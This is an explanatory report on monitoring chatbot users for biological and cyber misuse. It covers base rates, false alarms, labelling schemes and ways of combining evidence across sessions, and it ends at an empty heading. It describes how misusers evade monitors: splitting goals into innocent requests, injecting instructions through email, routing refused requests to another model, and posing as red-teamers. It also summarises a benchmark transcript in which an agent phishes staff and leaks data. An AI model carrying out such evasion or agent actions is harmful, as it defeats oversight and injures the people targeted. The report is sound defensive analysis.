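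The share who intend harm must be much smaller, and it is very hard to observe. Users occasionally reveal their intent. In one fraud network that OpenAI banned, people asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". But Anthropic points out that openly malicious users tend to be unsophisticated, since a more careful user can present the same work as legitimate research.

The share of people who could carry out an attack is also different, because it includes many who would never want to. A hospital's virologists may be more capable of causing an outbreak than anyone in R.I.S.E. was. One researcher in Anthropic's report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals, and seemed to have access to the virus. Anthropic does not say that this researcher, or any other in its biology cases, meant to hurt anyone.

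An attack requires someone with both the intent and the ability, and most people with both may never act. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* reports that few terrorists have considered biological agents, fewer have seriously tried to develop the capability, and fewer still have tried to use them.

A company can make a monitor look much better or worse by choosing which of these rates to use. If 90% of flagged users did ask about dangerous viruses, the monitor is good at recognising questions about viruses. But if the company wants to know who is planning an attack, every flag could still be wrong.

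### The same monitor at three base rates

Suppose a company has a monitor that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless users. It would be much more accurate than the algorithms in suicide research, which caught 45% of suicides with a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows the results of running the monitor once on 1.2 billion users.

| | Suicidal planning | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
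| Base rate | 0.15% | 1 in 100,000 (assumed) | 1 in 10 million (assumed) |
| True cases | 1.8 million | 12,000 | 120 |
| True cases flagged | 1.62 million | 10,800 | 108 |
| Harmless users flagged | About 12 million | About 12 million | About 12 million |
| Positive predictive value | About 12% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users explicitly show signs of suicidal planning. The other two base rates are assumptions for this example, and no one has measured either. A true case here means someone who intends serious harm and has some chance of causing it.

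The number of false alarms is almost the same in every column, because nearly everyone is harmless in all three. The number of true cases flagged differs, so about one flag in eight is correct for suicidal planning, one in 1,100 for cyber and one in 111,000 for biology.

One in eight may well be good enough for a gentler response. For biology, the company would have to review 12 million people to find 108. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 2 million hours, or a week's work for 50,000 people.

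Using the same monitor in all three columns overstates how well it would work for cyber and biology, where an attacker may ask only ordinary technical questions. The biological base rate is also too high, since the historical record suggests far fewer than 120 serious plotters at a time.

The cyber figure could easily be too low instead. If one user in 1,000 were a true case, the positive predictive value would be about 8%, not far below the figure for suicidal planning. Without the denominator, outsiders can't tell whether the same monitor would be nearly useless for cyber or about as good as it is for suicidal planning.

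### Why false alarms set the limit

Improving the monitor's sensitivity would barely raise its positive predictive value. Catching every attacker in the cyber column would raise that value only from 0.09% to 0.1%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it almost tenfold.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. Its hypothetical example is a small office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers record a million log entries a day. The example assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten entries. Software that examined the entries in groups of ten would judge 100,000 events a day, of which two were intrusions.

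Suppose the software catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. The office gets about three alarms a day, and two of them are real. If the software instead wrongly flags one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson argues that people will then stop caring when the alarm goes off.

His office had one security officer, who probably had other duties. There were no experiments on how such people handle false alarms, so he drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most people would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. He also mentioned old advice for burglars to tackle an alarm while the building is in normal use, because the guards will be used to it going off by mistake.

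Axelsson concluded that the limit on intrusion detection was how well a system could suppress false alarms, rather than how well it could recognise intrusions. In published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times his target, though a few came close to it. Some of the better results came from simulated traffic. In those tests, detection fell sharply when the attacks were new, but the harmless traffic varied little, so he suspected that false-alarm rates would be higher in real use. A chatbot monitor could have the same problem if its developers test it on one kind of harmless user and then release it to everybody.

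The arithmetic is sound, but the target of one in 100,000 depends on Axelsson's assumptions about his office, as he acknowledged. He also said it wasn't obvious how much data a system should examine before making a judgement. That choice matters greatly for cross-session monitoring, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of messages an account sends. If one message in 100,000 set off a false alarm and the errors were independent, a programmer who sent 5,000 messages a year would have about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm that year.

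### Screening in stages

The usual reply to Axelsson is that an alarm doesn't have to be the final decision. A company can run a quick check on everyone and a more careful one on the people it flags. The second check is then much easier to do well, because true cases are less rare in the flagged group than in the whole population.

In the cyber column, the first check flags about 12 million users, of whom 10,800 are true cases, so the base rate among flagged users is 0.09%, up from 0.001% among all users. If the second check also catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless users, it keeps 9,720 true cases and about 120,000 harmless users. The positive predictive value then rises to 7.5%.

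A third check of the same quality would raise it to about 88%. The company would also miss more attackers, because each check misses a tenth of those that reach it, and all three together would catch only 73% of the original 12,000. The trade-off still looks very good, and three mediocre checks seem to do what Axelsson thought would need one extraordinary detector.

Adding a second check works only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. The second check must be no more likely to flag harmless users whom the first check flagged than other harmless users. This is hard when both checks read the same conversation. If a security teacher's questions look like an attacker's to one model, they will probably look that way to another model, and perhaps to a tired human reviewer.

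Suppose one in ten of the first check's false alarms comes from people like this teacher, whose conversations look dangerous to anyone who reads them. The second check will keep all 1.2 million of them, along with 1% of the other harmless users. The positive predictive value is then about 0.7% instead of 7.5%. A third check doesn't help, because it keeps the same 1.2 million people and misses a few more attackers.

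Later checks need information that the earlier ones didn't have. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible. Vaccine researchers sometimes do similar work. Anthropic investigated further partly because the research was planned for a military institute. It then found that the request had come through a platform that disguised its users' locations and served dozens of life scientists. Investigators learned things from the institute and the disguised location that they might not have learned by rereading the request.

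The best large-scale example of staged screening came from a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how, for eleven months, Anthropic's blocking filters failed to run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors who were helping to train and test its models. Anthropic later had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read everything the contractors had written.

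The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have been dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

That is about one flagged transcript for every 111,000 exchanges, close to the rate Axelsson wanted for his office. So a modern model can be extremely selective. But a monitor that misses a lot can also raise few alarms, and this exercise didn't measure how much the model missed. The contractors also weren't typical users, since most were being paid to do particular tasks.

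The second stage sorted transcripts by who had written them and why, information the first stage had not used. This removed 95% of the flags with almost no effort, but it could also miss real misuse. Anthropic says that before April 2026 someone planning to misuse its models could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its suppliers, and the sorting would have set that person's transcripts aside as harmless. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had only about an 8% chance of including it.

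### What each field is missing

The companies already have much of the data they need to estimate a base rate for cyber misuse. OpenAI knows how many users it has and how many accounts it has restricted for cyber misuse. It could check a random sample of the accounts it didn't flag to estimate how many attackers it misses, though the sample would have to be very large if attackers are as rare as the table assumes. It could then publish a range for the base rate.

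OpenAI can use its 1.2 billion users as the denominator for any danger, but biology has too few known cases of misuse to estimate a rate reliably. Carus confirmed five terrorist uses of a biological agent in a century, and Anthropic doesn't claim harmful intent in any of its five biological cases. Even with perfect records of what its users wrote, OpenAI could find almost no cases to count. The assumed misuse rate of one in 10 million could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, and it might take decades to find out.

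## What should a monitor be taught to recognise: intent, capability or harm done?

Before a company can train or test a monitor, someone has to mark which examples it should flag. For suicide, that person can in principle find out whether the user later made an attempt. For biology and cyber, they could look for any of four things, and their choice can change whether the same account should be flagged.

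Suppose a virologist spends a month planning bird flu experiments with a chatbot, which helps her design a study. She says the work is for pandemic preparedness. Her stated intent is harmless, but the help she obtained may be worrying. She connects from a country where the company doesn't offer its service, so she has certainly broken the usage policy. Nobody has fallen ill, so there is no confirmed harm.

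| Label | Who can assign it | How soon | How reliably | Error it builds in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | Anyone who reads the conversation | At once | Well when the user is open, badly when the reader has to guess | Misses anyone who lies or keeps quiet |
| Help obtained towards a harmful project | A subject expert, or a model following an expert's guide | At once | Well for a single answer | Counts legitimate researchers who need the same help |
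| Breach of a usage policy | The company | Minutes to weeks | Well for clear rules, such as those on location | Follows the company's rules, which may have little to do with danger |
| Confirmed harm | Victims, investigators and courts | Hours to years, or never | Very well when there is evidence | Misses attacks that failed or that nobody noticed |

Confirmed harm is an outcome label and the other three are proxies.

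### Five biological cases without a verdict

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report shows that intent is hard to label, even for investigators who can see much more than one conversation. All five of its biological cases involved working scientists.

| What the researcher was doing | Signs in the science | Signs in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for a grant to study chikungunya virus | The project would make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A military institute would host the work, and the request came through a platform that hid its users' location |
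| Planning bird flu experiments over several weeks | The plan included mutations linked to adaptation to mammals and spread through the air | A disguised location and an auto-generated email name, but a credible institution |
| Applying for a grant to study orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | The project looked for genes that shut down an immune defence | A state-associated laboratory, using a reseller's account opened from a random email address |
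| Building an atlas of venom toxins, and software to optimise them | The atlas covered both painkilling and paralysing targets | State support, in a place where compliance assessments had raised concerns about weapons uses of such toxins |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | The work covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus | The researcher told Claude to keep the agents' descriptions vague in progress reports |

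Everything in the middle column could have a peaceful explanation. The orthopoxvirus project, for instance, was meant to show that deleting a gene weakens the virus in mice. That is useful for making a vaccine, but it also identifies a gene that someone with harmful aims would want to keep. The venom researcher's stated goal was to develop new painkillers and antidepressants.

The right-hand column isn't decisive either, although it looks worse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, put the cases to Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who pointed out that the American military also pays for research on infectious diseases, to protect its troops. Researchers who bypass a regional block may want secrecy, or they may just want the best model for their work. Koblentz said nobody could tell from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons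 programme. To judge that, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding and any other evidence that the country has an active programme, hardly any of which would normally be in a chat.

Andrew Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defense, read the same report before its release. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Nothing Anthropic has published establishes that, though Weber may turn out to be right. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya grant, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". If Weber and Koblentz were labelling training data, Weber would have marked these accounts as weapons development and Koblentz would have marked them as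 unknown.

Sometimes even the user couldn't supply the right label. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Labelling their intent "harmless" would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find the programme.

A link to a worrying institution is also weak evidence by itself. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A worrying topic may be weaker evidence still. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) started with nearly 20,100 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned "gain of function", the term for giving an organism a new or enhanced property. After several rounds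 of checking by software and people, 145 of them (0.7%) appeared to be dangerous.

When users state their intent, it can still be valuable to a monitor. In another case from Anthropic's report, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and to draft tenders and requests for quotes. Each task looked mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings that explicitly described the work as a way to evade European trade controls. The briefings changed the meaning of the other tasks, much as Monday's message changed the meaning of the list of who should get the guitar. Cross-session monitoring could work well on people who are this open about their intent.

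### Experts who disagree about biology

A company might ask specialists to settle the hard cases. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025) tested how far specialists agree. Eighteen people with experience of reviewing dual-use research each assessed up to four real student projects. For each project, they received a briefing of four to eight pages and worked through questions adapted from American government guidance.

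For two of the projects, the experts' ratings spanned four of the five risk levels. The experts also said which of eight precautions they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the project. Two experts who had read the same briefing agreed on 60% of the precautions on average, barely better than chance. The experts recommended about 30% of the precautions, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 58%.

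Greene and colleagues also asked the experts what share of current synthetic biology research could be misused to cause serious harm with little or no modification. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100%. The experts' ratings of the projects varied about as much as those of 49 students.

Experts may do better on a company's data. Greene and colleagues chose borderline projects from a competition that bans work with the most dangerous pathogens, so the experts never saw an obvious case. The experts also worked alone, whereas real review committees discuss each project. Several of them said the job was hard because they couldn't question the project team, but a reviewer at an AI company usually can't question the user either, so this limitation makes the study more relevant to chatbots.

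Discussion might not help as much as it seems. Two of the eight experts who assessed a project to protect crops, using insects to carry helpful viruses, would have stopped it. Greene and colleagues calculated that a committee of five drawn from such experts would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop it. In the same way, a company that gives each difficult account to one small team will train its monitor on that team's tolerance for risk. (The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed more often, but they were judging an answer in front of them, which is an easier task.)

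### Labelling the help instead of the person

People can agree much more easily on what a model disclosed, because the evidence is all in the transcript. In *BioDisclose* (2026), two annotators read 250 answers to biomedical requests and graded how much critical detail each one disclosed on a four-level scale. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An automated grader matched the final human labels 91% of the time, which matters if a company wants to label millions of answers.

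In a similar approach for cyber, annotators for *CyberDualEval* (2026) estimated how much work someone would still have to do before misusing a proof-of-concept exploit in practice. They had instructions to ignore any stated purpose, such as "for research" or "authorized". If the remaining work was hard to judge, they considered what kind of practitioner could finish it.

The help can also be sorted by who should have it. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 biology prompts in three tiers. The top tier covers the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as getting round the screening of DNA orders, and models should refuse it to general users. The middle tier is dual-use material suitable for verified scientists, and the bottom tier should be available to everyone. The set includes only prompts on which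 reviewers reached consensus over three rounds. That makes the labels cleaner but tends to leave out prompts that experts can't agree on, which are likely to be the hardest for a monitor to classify.

Some content is ambiguous however carefully anyone labels it. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier for dangerous proteins that raised three false alarms, one on a protein from tick saliva that researchers use to study blood clotting. All three proteins had a medical or research use and a suspicious origin. The same ambiguity caused the classifier's misses. Anthropic's venom researcher was working with similarly ambiguous material.

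A label for help that is based on the transcript measures the user's access to information. It may overstate how close the user is to a weapon, because someone who can read instructions may not be able to follow them. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which access to AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant overall advantage in virology laboratory work, although there were signs of some benefit on individual steps.

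A company can also see only the help its own models gave. The developer behind the chikungunya platform built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them, with a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Even if Anthropic had kept a perfect capability inventory for these users (a running list of the parts of a harmful project they had obtained), the list would have lacked the most sensitive parts.

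### What a ban teaches

Policy breaches are convenient labels because the company already has many of them, but a breach often stands in for something the company couldn't prove. With the venom researcher and both accounts in the toxin redesign case, Anthropic could show where the users were but not what they wanted the toxins for. It banned them for using Claude from unsupported regions.

If those bans went into a training set marked "biological misuse", the monitor would partly learn to recognise disguised locations. It would flag a cancer researcher in an unsupported country and miss a would-be poisoner on an ordinary home connection in Ohio. The bans are still useful data if each one is labelled with the rule the user broke.

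Refusals and blocks are no better. Anthropic's biology classifier is designed to keep known weapons out of novices' hands, so it let most of the venom and toxin work through. It didn't block the orthopoxvirus application either. A monitor that treated unblocked work as harmless would have learned to ignore at least three of the five cases Anthropic published. Refusals also change quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, weeks after the first test, three models' refusal rates on risky prompts had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. A model could therefore refuse a question in May and answer it in July, or the reverse.

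### When a victim can settle it

In cyber, someone outside the AI company can often tell what happened without guessing at the intruder's state of mind. A suspected Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's report stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. The authority can check whether the records left its network and compare each login with a list of authorised users.

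Biology has no equivalent short of an outbreak, and no company can wait for one in order to label its data.

Harm is usually confirmed too late to stop the attack that caused it. One breach in Anthropic's report went from first access to mass data theft within hours. Confirmed harm is still a valuable training label, because developers can go back to the earlier conversations and see what an attack looked like while it was under way. But it has the same gap as police referrals for violence, because if the company steps in early enough, there is no victim and the record contains only a suspicion.

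Even harm done needs careful labelling, because it can be hard to tell whether the harm happened and who caused it. Attackers exaggerate, so their own statements are weak evidence. Intruders at one energy company said they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in people's homes, and Anthropic reports this only as a claim. In other intrusions, attackers stole a customer's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack more organisations. Labelling that account as an attacker's would have blamed the customer, who was one of the victims.

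### Who gave permission?

A monitor can sometimes label a request from the act alone, and Anthropic's cyber rules show when it can't. In a post on the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
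| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking in with permission), writing exploits, bug bounty work | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malicious software apart | Allow, apart from mistakes |

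The first category comes closest to a label that needs no context, although Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly use some of its techniques. The second covers things that security professionals do every day because criminals do them. Anthropic says the question that separates the two is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A penetration tester and a criminal could send the same 200 messages, and the difference would be the tester's signed contract, which the tester has no reason to paste into a chat.

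Some users mention their authorisation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) sorts such mentions by strength, counting "authorized", "training exercise" and the names of hacking competitions as strong signals, and "our network" and "pentest" as weak ones. This is a reasonable way to sort prompts from people known to be defenders, but it would be poor at finding attackers because they can use the same words.

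Experts agree closely on whether a request is allowed when they have evidence about permission. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three annotators with security experience read a policy, a request and the evidence about permission, then decided separately whether the request was allowed. All three agreed on 186 of 200 cases, a kappa of 0.91. Discussing the other 14 changed the majority's verdict in only three. By contrast, the experts who sorted requests for *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) chose labels through discussion, because the classification often depended on incomplete information about authorisation and operational detail. They reserved a third of the final 150 requests for ambiguous cases.

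These studies suggest that many disputes about cyber labels are about missing paperwork, which a company can ask for. Anthropic does this through a verification programme for professionals whose permitted testing Claude would otherwise block. The studies don't show that security experts are better judges than biologists, since checking a request against a policy is a different job from estimating how someone might misuse a discovery.

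Paperwork can also mislead. One of the intruders in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the intruder had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, a receipt for either payment would have looked like strong evidence of honest work.

Permission also does less to justify risky work in biology than in cyber. A bank that hires a tester owns the network that an intrusion would damage, so its consent makes the test legitimate. But nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who might catch a virus. The military institute in the chikungunya case may well have approved the research, but that would not reassure anyone worried about the institute itself.

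### When does harm begin?

A label for a whole conversation also doesn't show when things went wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests this with about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. In some harmful transcripts, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In others, a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email.

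One transcript has 72 messages, numbered from 0. At message 14 the agent drafts an email to trick a company's staff into revealing their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending it. It then collects the replies, logs in as an employee and copies financial information. At message 67 it says it will send the information to an outsider, and at message 68 it does.

Pramod and colleagues call messages 25 to 68 the harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to something harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the user's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. A flag on the draft is too early, because an unsent draft does no harm, and a flag at message 71 is too late.

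The table shows results on the split requests for four of the 17 monitor configurations tested. The third column gives the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flagged at any point, when it may wrongly flag at most 10% of the harmless ones.

| What the monitor judged | AUC | Flagged anywhere | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
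| The intent of all the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, after reading everything so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that a first model had picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the best AUC has the worst timing. AUC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful transcripts above harmless ones, using each transcript's highest score, so a monitor that flags a transcript at message 1 does as well as one that flags it at message 25. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the best alarm threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold in advance lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

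Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what it triggers. If ChatGPT answered a little more carefully after the password email, few people would object. Banning the user at that point would punish them for something that hadn't happened yet.

The same flag can be correct or a false alarm, depending on what the monitor is meant to recognise. Pramod and colleagues edited copies of harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses to continue. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the copies on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. But someone looking for users with bad intentions would count them as correct, because the user made the same requests as in the original.

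The labels for the harm window are also somewhat unreliable. Claude Opus 5, an AI model, labelled where each window opened for the split requests. A second company's model labelled 40 of these transcripts and picked the same message in 27. The two models mostly disagreed about whether an act was harmful, not when it happened. In 105 of the 1,164 transcripts built around a harmful goal, Opus found no concretely harmful act. The benchmark also contains only single conversations, and the typical harm window for split requests is about ten messages. Finding where harm begins in three months of an account's history is probably much harder.

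### A record for one account

A yes-or-no label loses most of these distinctions. A better record would have a separate field for each question and let the labeller enter "unknown" in any of them. Here is how it might look for two of Anthropic's cases, based on what the company has published.

| Field | Venom researcher | Suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Built a toxin atlas and design software | Broke into a software company and took data from about 200 of its customers |
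| Evidence for purpose | Stated aim of new medicines; state support; purpose unknown | Links to a group known for theft and extortion |
| Authorisation | Unknown | None |
| Rule broken | Use from an unsupported region | Hacking and data theft |
| Harm | None known | Confirmed theft |
| Severity | Unknown without expert review | High |
| Labeller's confidence | High about the act, low about the purpose | High |

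The record should cover a period of activity rather than a person, since people can steal accounts or share them, as the reseller's customers did in the orthopoxvirus case.

For severity, a company could adapt Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It runs from 0 to 4, and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. One of its tests is how much the output adds to what an attacker could already do with available tools. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. Severity ratings therefore need dates, or old labels will train the monitor to flag outputs that are no longer serious.

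Labellers should record their confidence separately for each field, because they can be certain what a user did without knowing why. It also helps to record how they reached each answer. Annotators for *CyberDualEval* could ask for a model's opinion, and the software logged whether they had looked at it before giving their own. Without that log, a company might mistake copied answers for independent agreement with the model.

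When the fields are kept separate, a company can train a monitor on what a transcript can show, mainly the act and the help obtained. Judging purpose and authorisation requires evidence from outside the transcript. Anthropic came to much the same view after its five cases, writing that in highly technical dual-use areas it is "not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user", and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

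The statistics must also account for cases marked "unknown". Suppose reviewers examine 100 flagged accounts and decide that 10 are harmful and 30 harmless, while the other 60 could be either. The positive predictive value is then between 10% and 70%. Leaving out the undecided accounts would give 25%, but that figure would be right only if the undecided accounts were harmful at the same rate as the decided ones.

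## How can evidence from separate conversations be added up?

A company with careful records of fifty conversations still has to combine them into one judgement about the user. Probability theory has a rule for this, but using it properly requires knowing how attackers and harmless users behave over many conversations. OpenAI and academic researchers have tried three simpler methods: passing a written summary to the next conversation, keeping the most suspicious messages, and keeping a list of what the user has obtained.

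### The rule for combining evidence

The rule is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 99,999. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so for *n* sessions (separate conversations):

log-odds after *n* sessions = prior log-odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

The prior is the base rate, and LR₁ is the likelihood ratio of the first conversation. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning a serious attack, and a user has several conversations of a kind that is three times as common among attackers as among harmless users.

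| Sessions with a ratio of 3 | Combined ratio | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 37% |
| 11 | 177,147 | 64% |

A single session barely changes the probability that a user is an attacker, but eleven sessions make it more likely than not. If the rule worked this well in practice, a company could find attackers without seeing any alarming conversations.

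Evidence can also count in the user's favour. If each ordinary conversation, such as one about pasta, had a ratio of 0.9, about 115 of them would cancel out the eleven suspicious ones. This would protect harmless people who use a chatbot for many things, but an attacker could get the same protection by having many ordinary conversations.

### When the conversations share an explanation

The ratios can be multiplied only if the sessions are independent. Among harmless users, having one suspicious conversation must not make another more likely.

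A vaccine researcher's conversations don't meet this condition. In three weekly conversations, she asks how a flu virus enters cells, how to keep her cell cultures alive, and why an antibody has stopped working. Her job explains all three, so after the first, the other two are to be expected.

Suppose one harmless user in 1,000 does work like hers and has such conversations as often as an attacker would. A series of these conversations, however long, can then be at most 1,000 times as probable from an attacker as from a harmless user, because one harmless user in 1,000 is as likely as an attacker to produce it. Eleven sessions have a combined ratio of just under 1,000 instead of 177,147, so the probability that the user is an attacker is about 1% instead of 64%. After a hundred sessions, it would still be about 1%. If only one harmless user in 10,000 did this work, the probability could reach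 at most about 9%.

To get past the ceiling, the company needs evidence from outside the conversations, such as confirmation from her institute.

Suicidal users' conversations aren't independent either. A man who writes bleakly on Monday will probably write bleakly on Tuesday, but both conversations are usually explained by his distress, which the monitor is meant to detect. In biology, a user's conversations usually resemble each other because of the user's job rather than any intent to cause harm.

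### More checks, more false alarms

A company could check each session separately and flag the user if any session looks bad enough, without adding anything up. But the more sessions someone has, the more likely they are to be flagged by mistake. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, and the errors are independent, someone with 300 harmless sessions has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). To bring that down to 1%, the check could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 30,000.

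Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use labelled examples to choose an alarm threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over a whole harmless sequence below a set limit. The method stayed within its limits in their tests, which covered single conversations and answers rather than several sessions. But in conversations where testers had tried to get harmful answers out of a model, it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the classifier supplying the scores, which had not been trained for that task.

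The limit is also an average over harmless users, so a company could meet a 1% limit and still flag every virologist it serves, if virologists are less than 1% of its users.

Another approach is to keep multiplying the ratios and raise an alarm only when the product reaches 1/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most α, however long the monitoring lasts, so the same limit applies to somebody who uses ChatGPT every day for ten years and somebody who tries it for a week. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the product has to reach 1,000, which takes seven sessions with a ratio of 3 each. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) uses a general form of this result to detect machine-written text.

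This guarantee also requires harmless users to fit the model, meaning that their next ratio must average no more than 1, whatever has happened so far. The vaccine researcher's ratios average more than 1 because her work keeps producing suspicious conversations, so her total climbs until it sets off the alarm.

### Passing on a written summary

OpenAI's safety summaries don't seem to involve any explicit arithmetic. The evidence gets combined when ChatGPT reads an earlier note alongside a later request.

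This has a real advantage over adding up scores, because a model that reads can notice a shared explanation. If the note says that the user runs a vaccine laboratory, a tenth question about flu tells the model almost nothing new. (An attacker can also claim to run a vaccine laboratory, so the note should record this as a claim.)

But a note is much less useful when nothing in the first conversation seems worth recording. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that compressing a user's history is the wrong approach when the user assembles something harmful from innocent-looking parts, since no one can tell in advance which parts will matter. They are probably right, at least for users who never say anything alarming.

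A system that keeps notes can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a note wrongly records that a user wants to break into a company's network. His next question, about passwords, looks suspicious because of the note, so the system writes a second one. The file now has two worrying entries from one mistake. OpenAI's factuality scores imply that some notes contain mistakes, and OpenAI hasn't said how it stops them from reinforcing each other.

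### Keeping the most suspicious messages

A message store keeps the user's own words. A classifier scores every message for suspicion, the system keeps the highest-scoring ones, and a language model reads them together and gives a verdict. A new message replaces the least suspicious one in the store if it scores higher.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a store of up to 30 messages per user on questions about biology and cyber. The simulated users had histories of 10 to 400 messages. The store raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the larger of two models read it, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller model, so the benefit depends on how well the model can use the stored messages.

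The harmless users in the test also asked technical questions that leading models will answer, which makes the test much fairer than comparing attackers with people who want recipes. However, false alarms rose significantly when most of an attacker's messages were harmless.

In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested whether it makes sense to discard messages when current models can read enormous amounts of text. The test used a benchmark called CSTM-Bench, which has 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios are plainly innocent, and the other half look like attacks, for instance because a long run of routine approvals ends with one more request. The table gives the results for a version in which an AI model reworded the attacks to make each session look innocent.

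| What the monitor read | Attacks caught | False alarms, plainly innocent | False alarms, attack-like but harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A store of 50 messages | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The same model did better with 50 messages than with the full log. The full log fit easily, never taking up more than about 15% of what the model could read at once. Azarafrooz suggests that the harmless material obscured the signal. Pramod and colleagues mention a similar finding from research on supervising AI agents, where monitors often do better when given less information.

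These results come from only 14 scenarios, though, so a rate of 3 in 14 is compatible with a true rate from 8% to 48%, and 7 in 14 with one from 27% to 73%. Azarafrooz says that readers should treat every figure as directional, and notes that all the monitors used models from one company. Most of the attacks also target a business's own AI agent, for example to make it leak data, so the benchmark provides little evidence about users who gradually collect dangerous help from a chatbot.

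### Keeping a list of what the user has obtained

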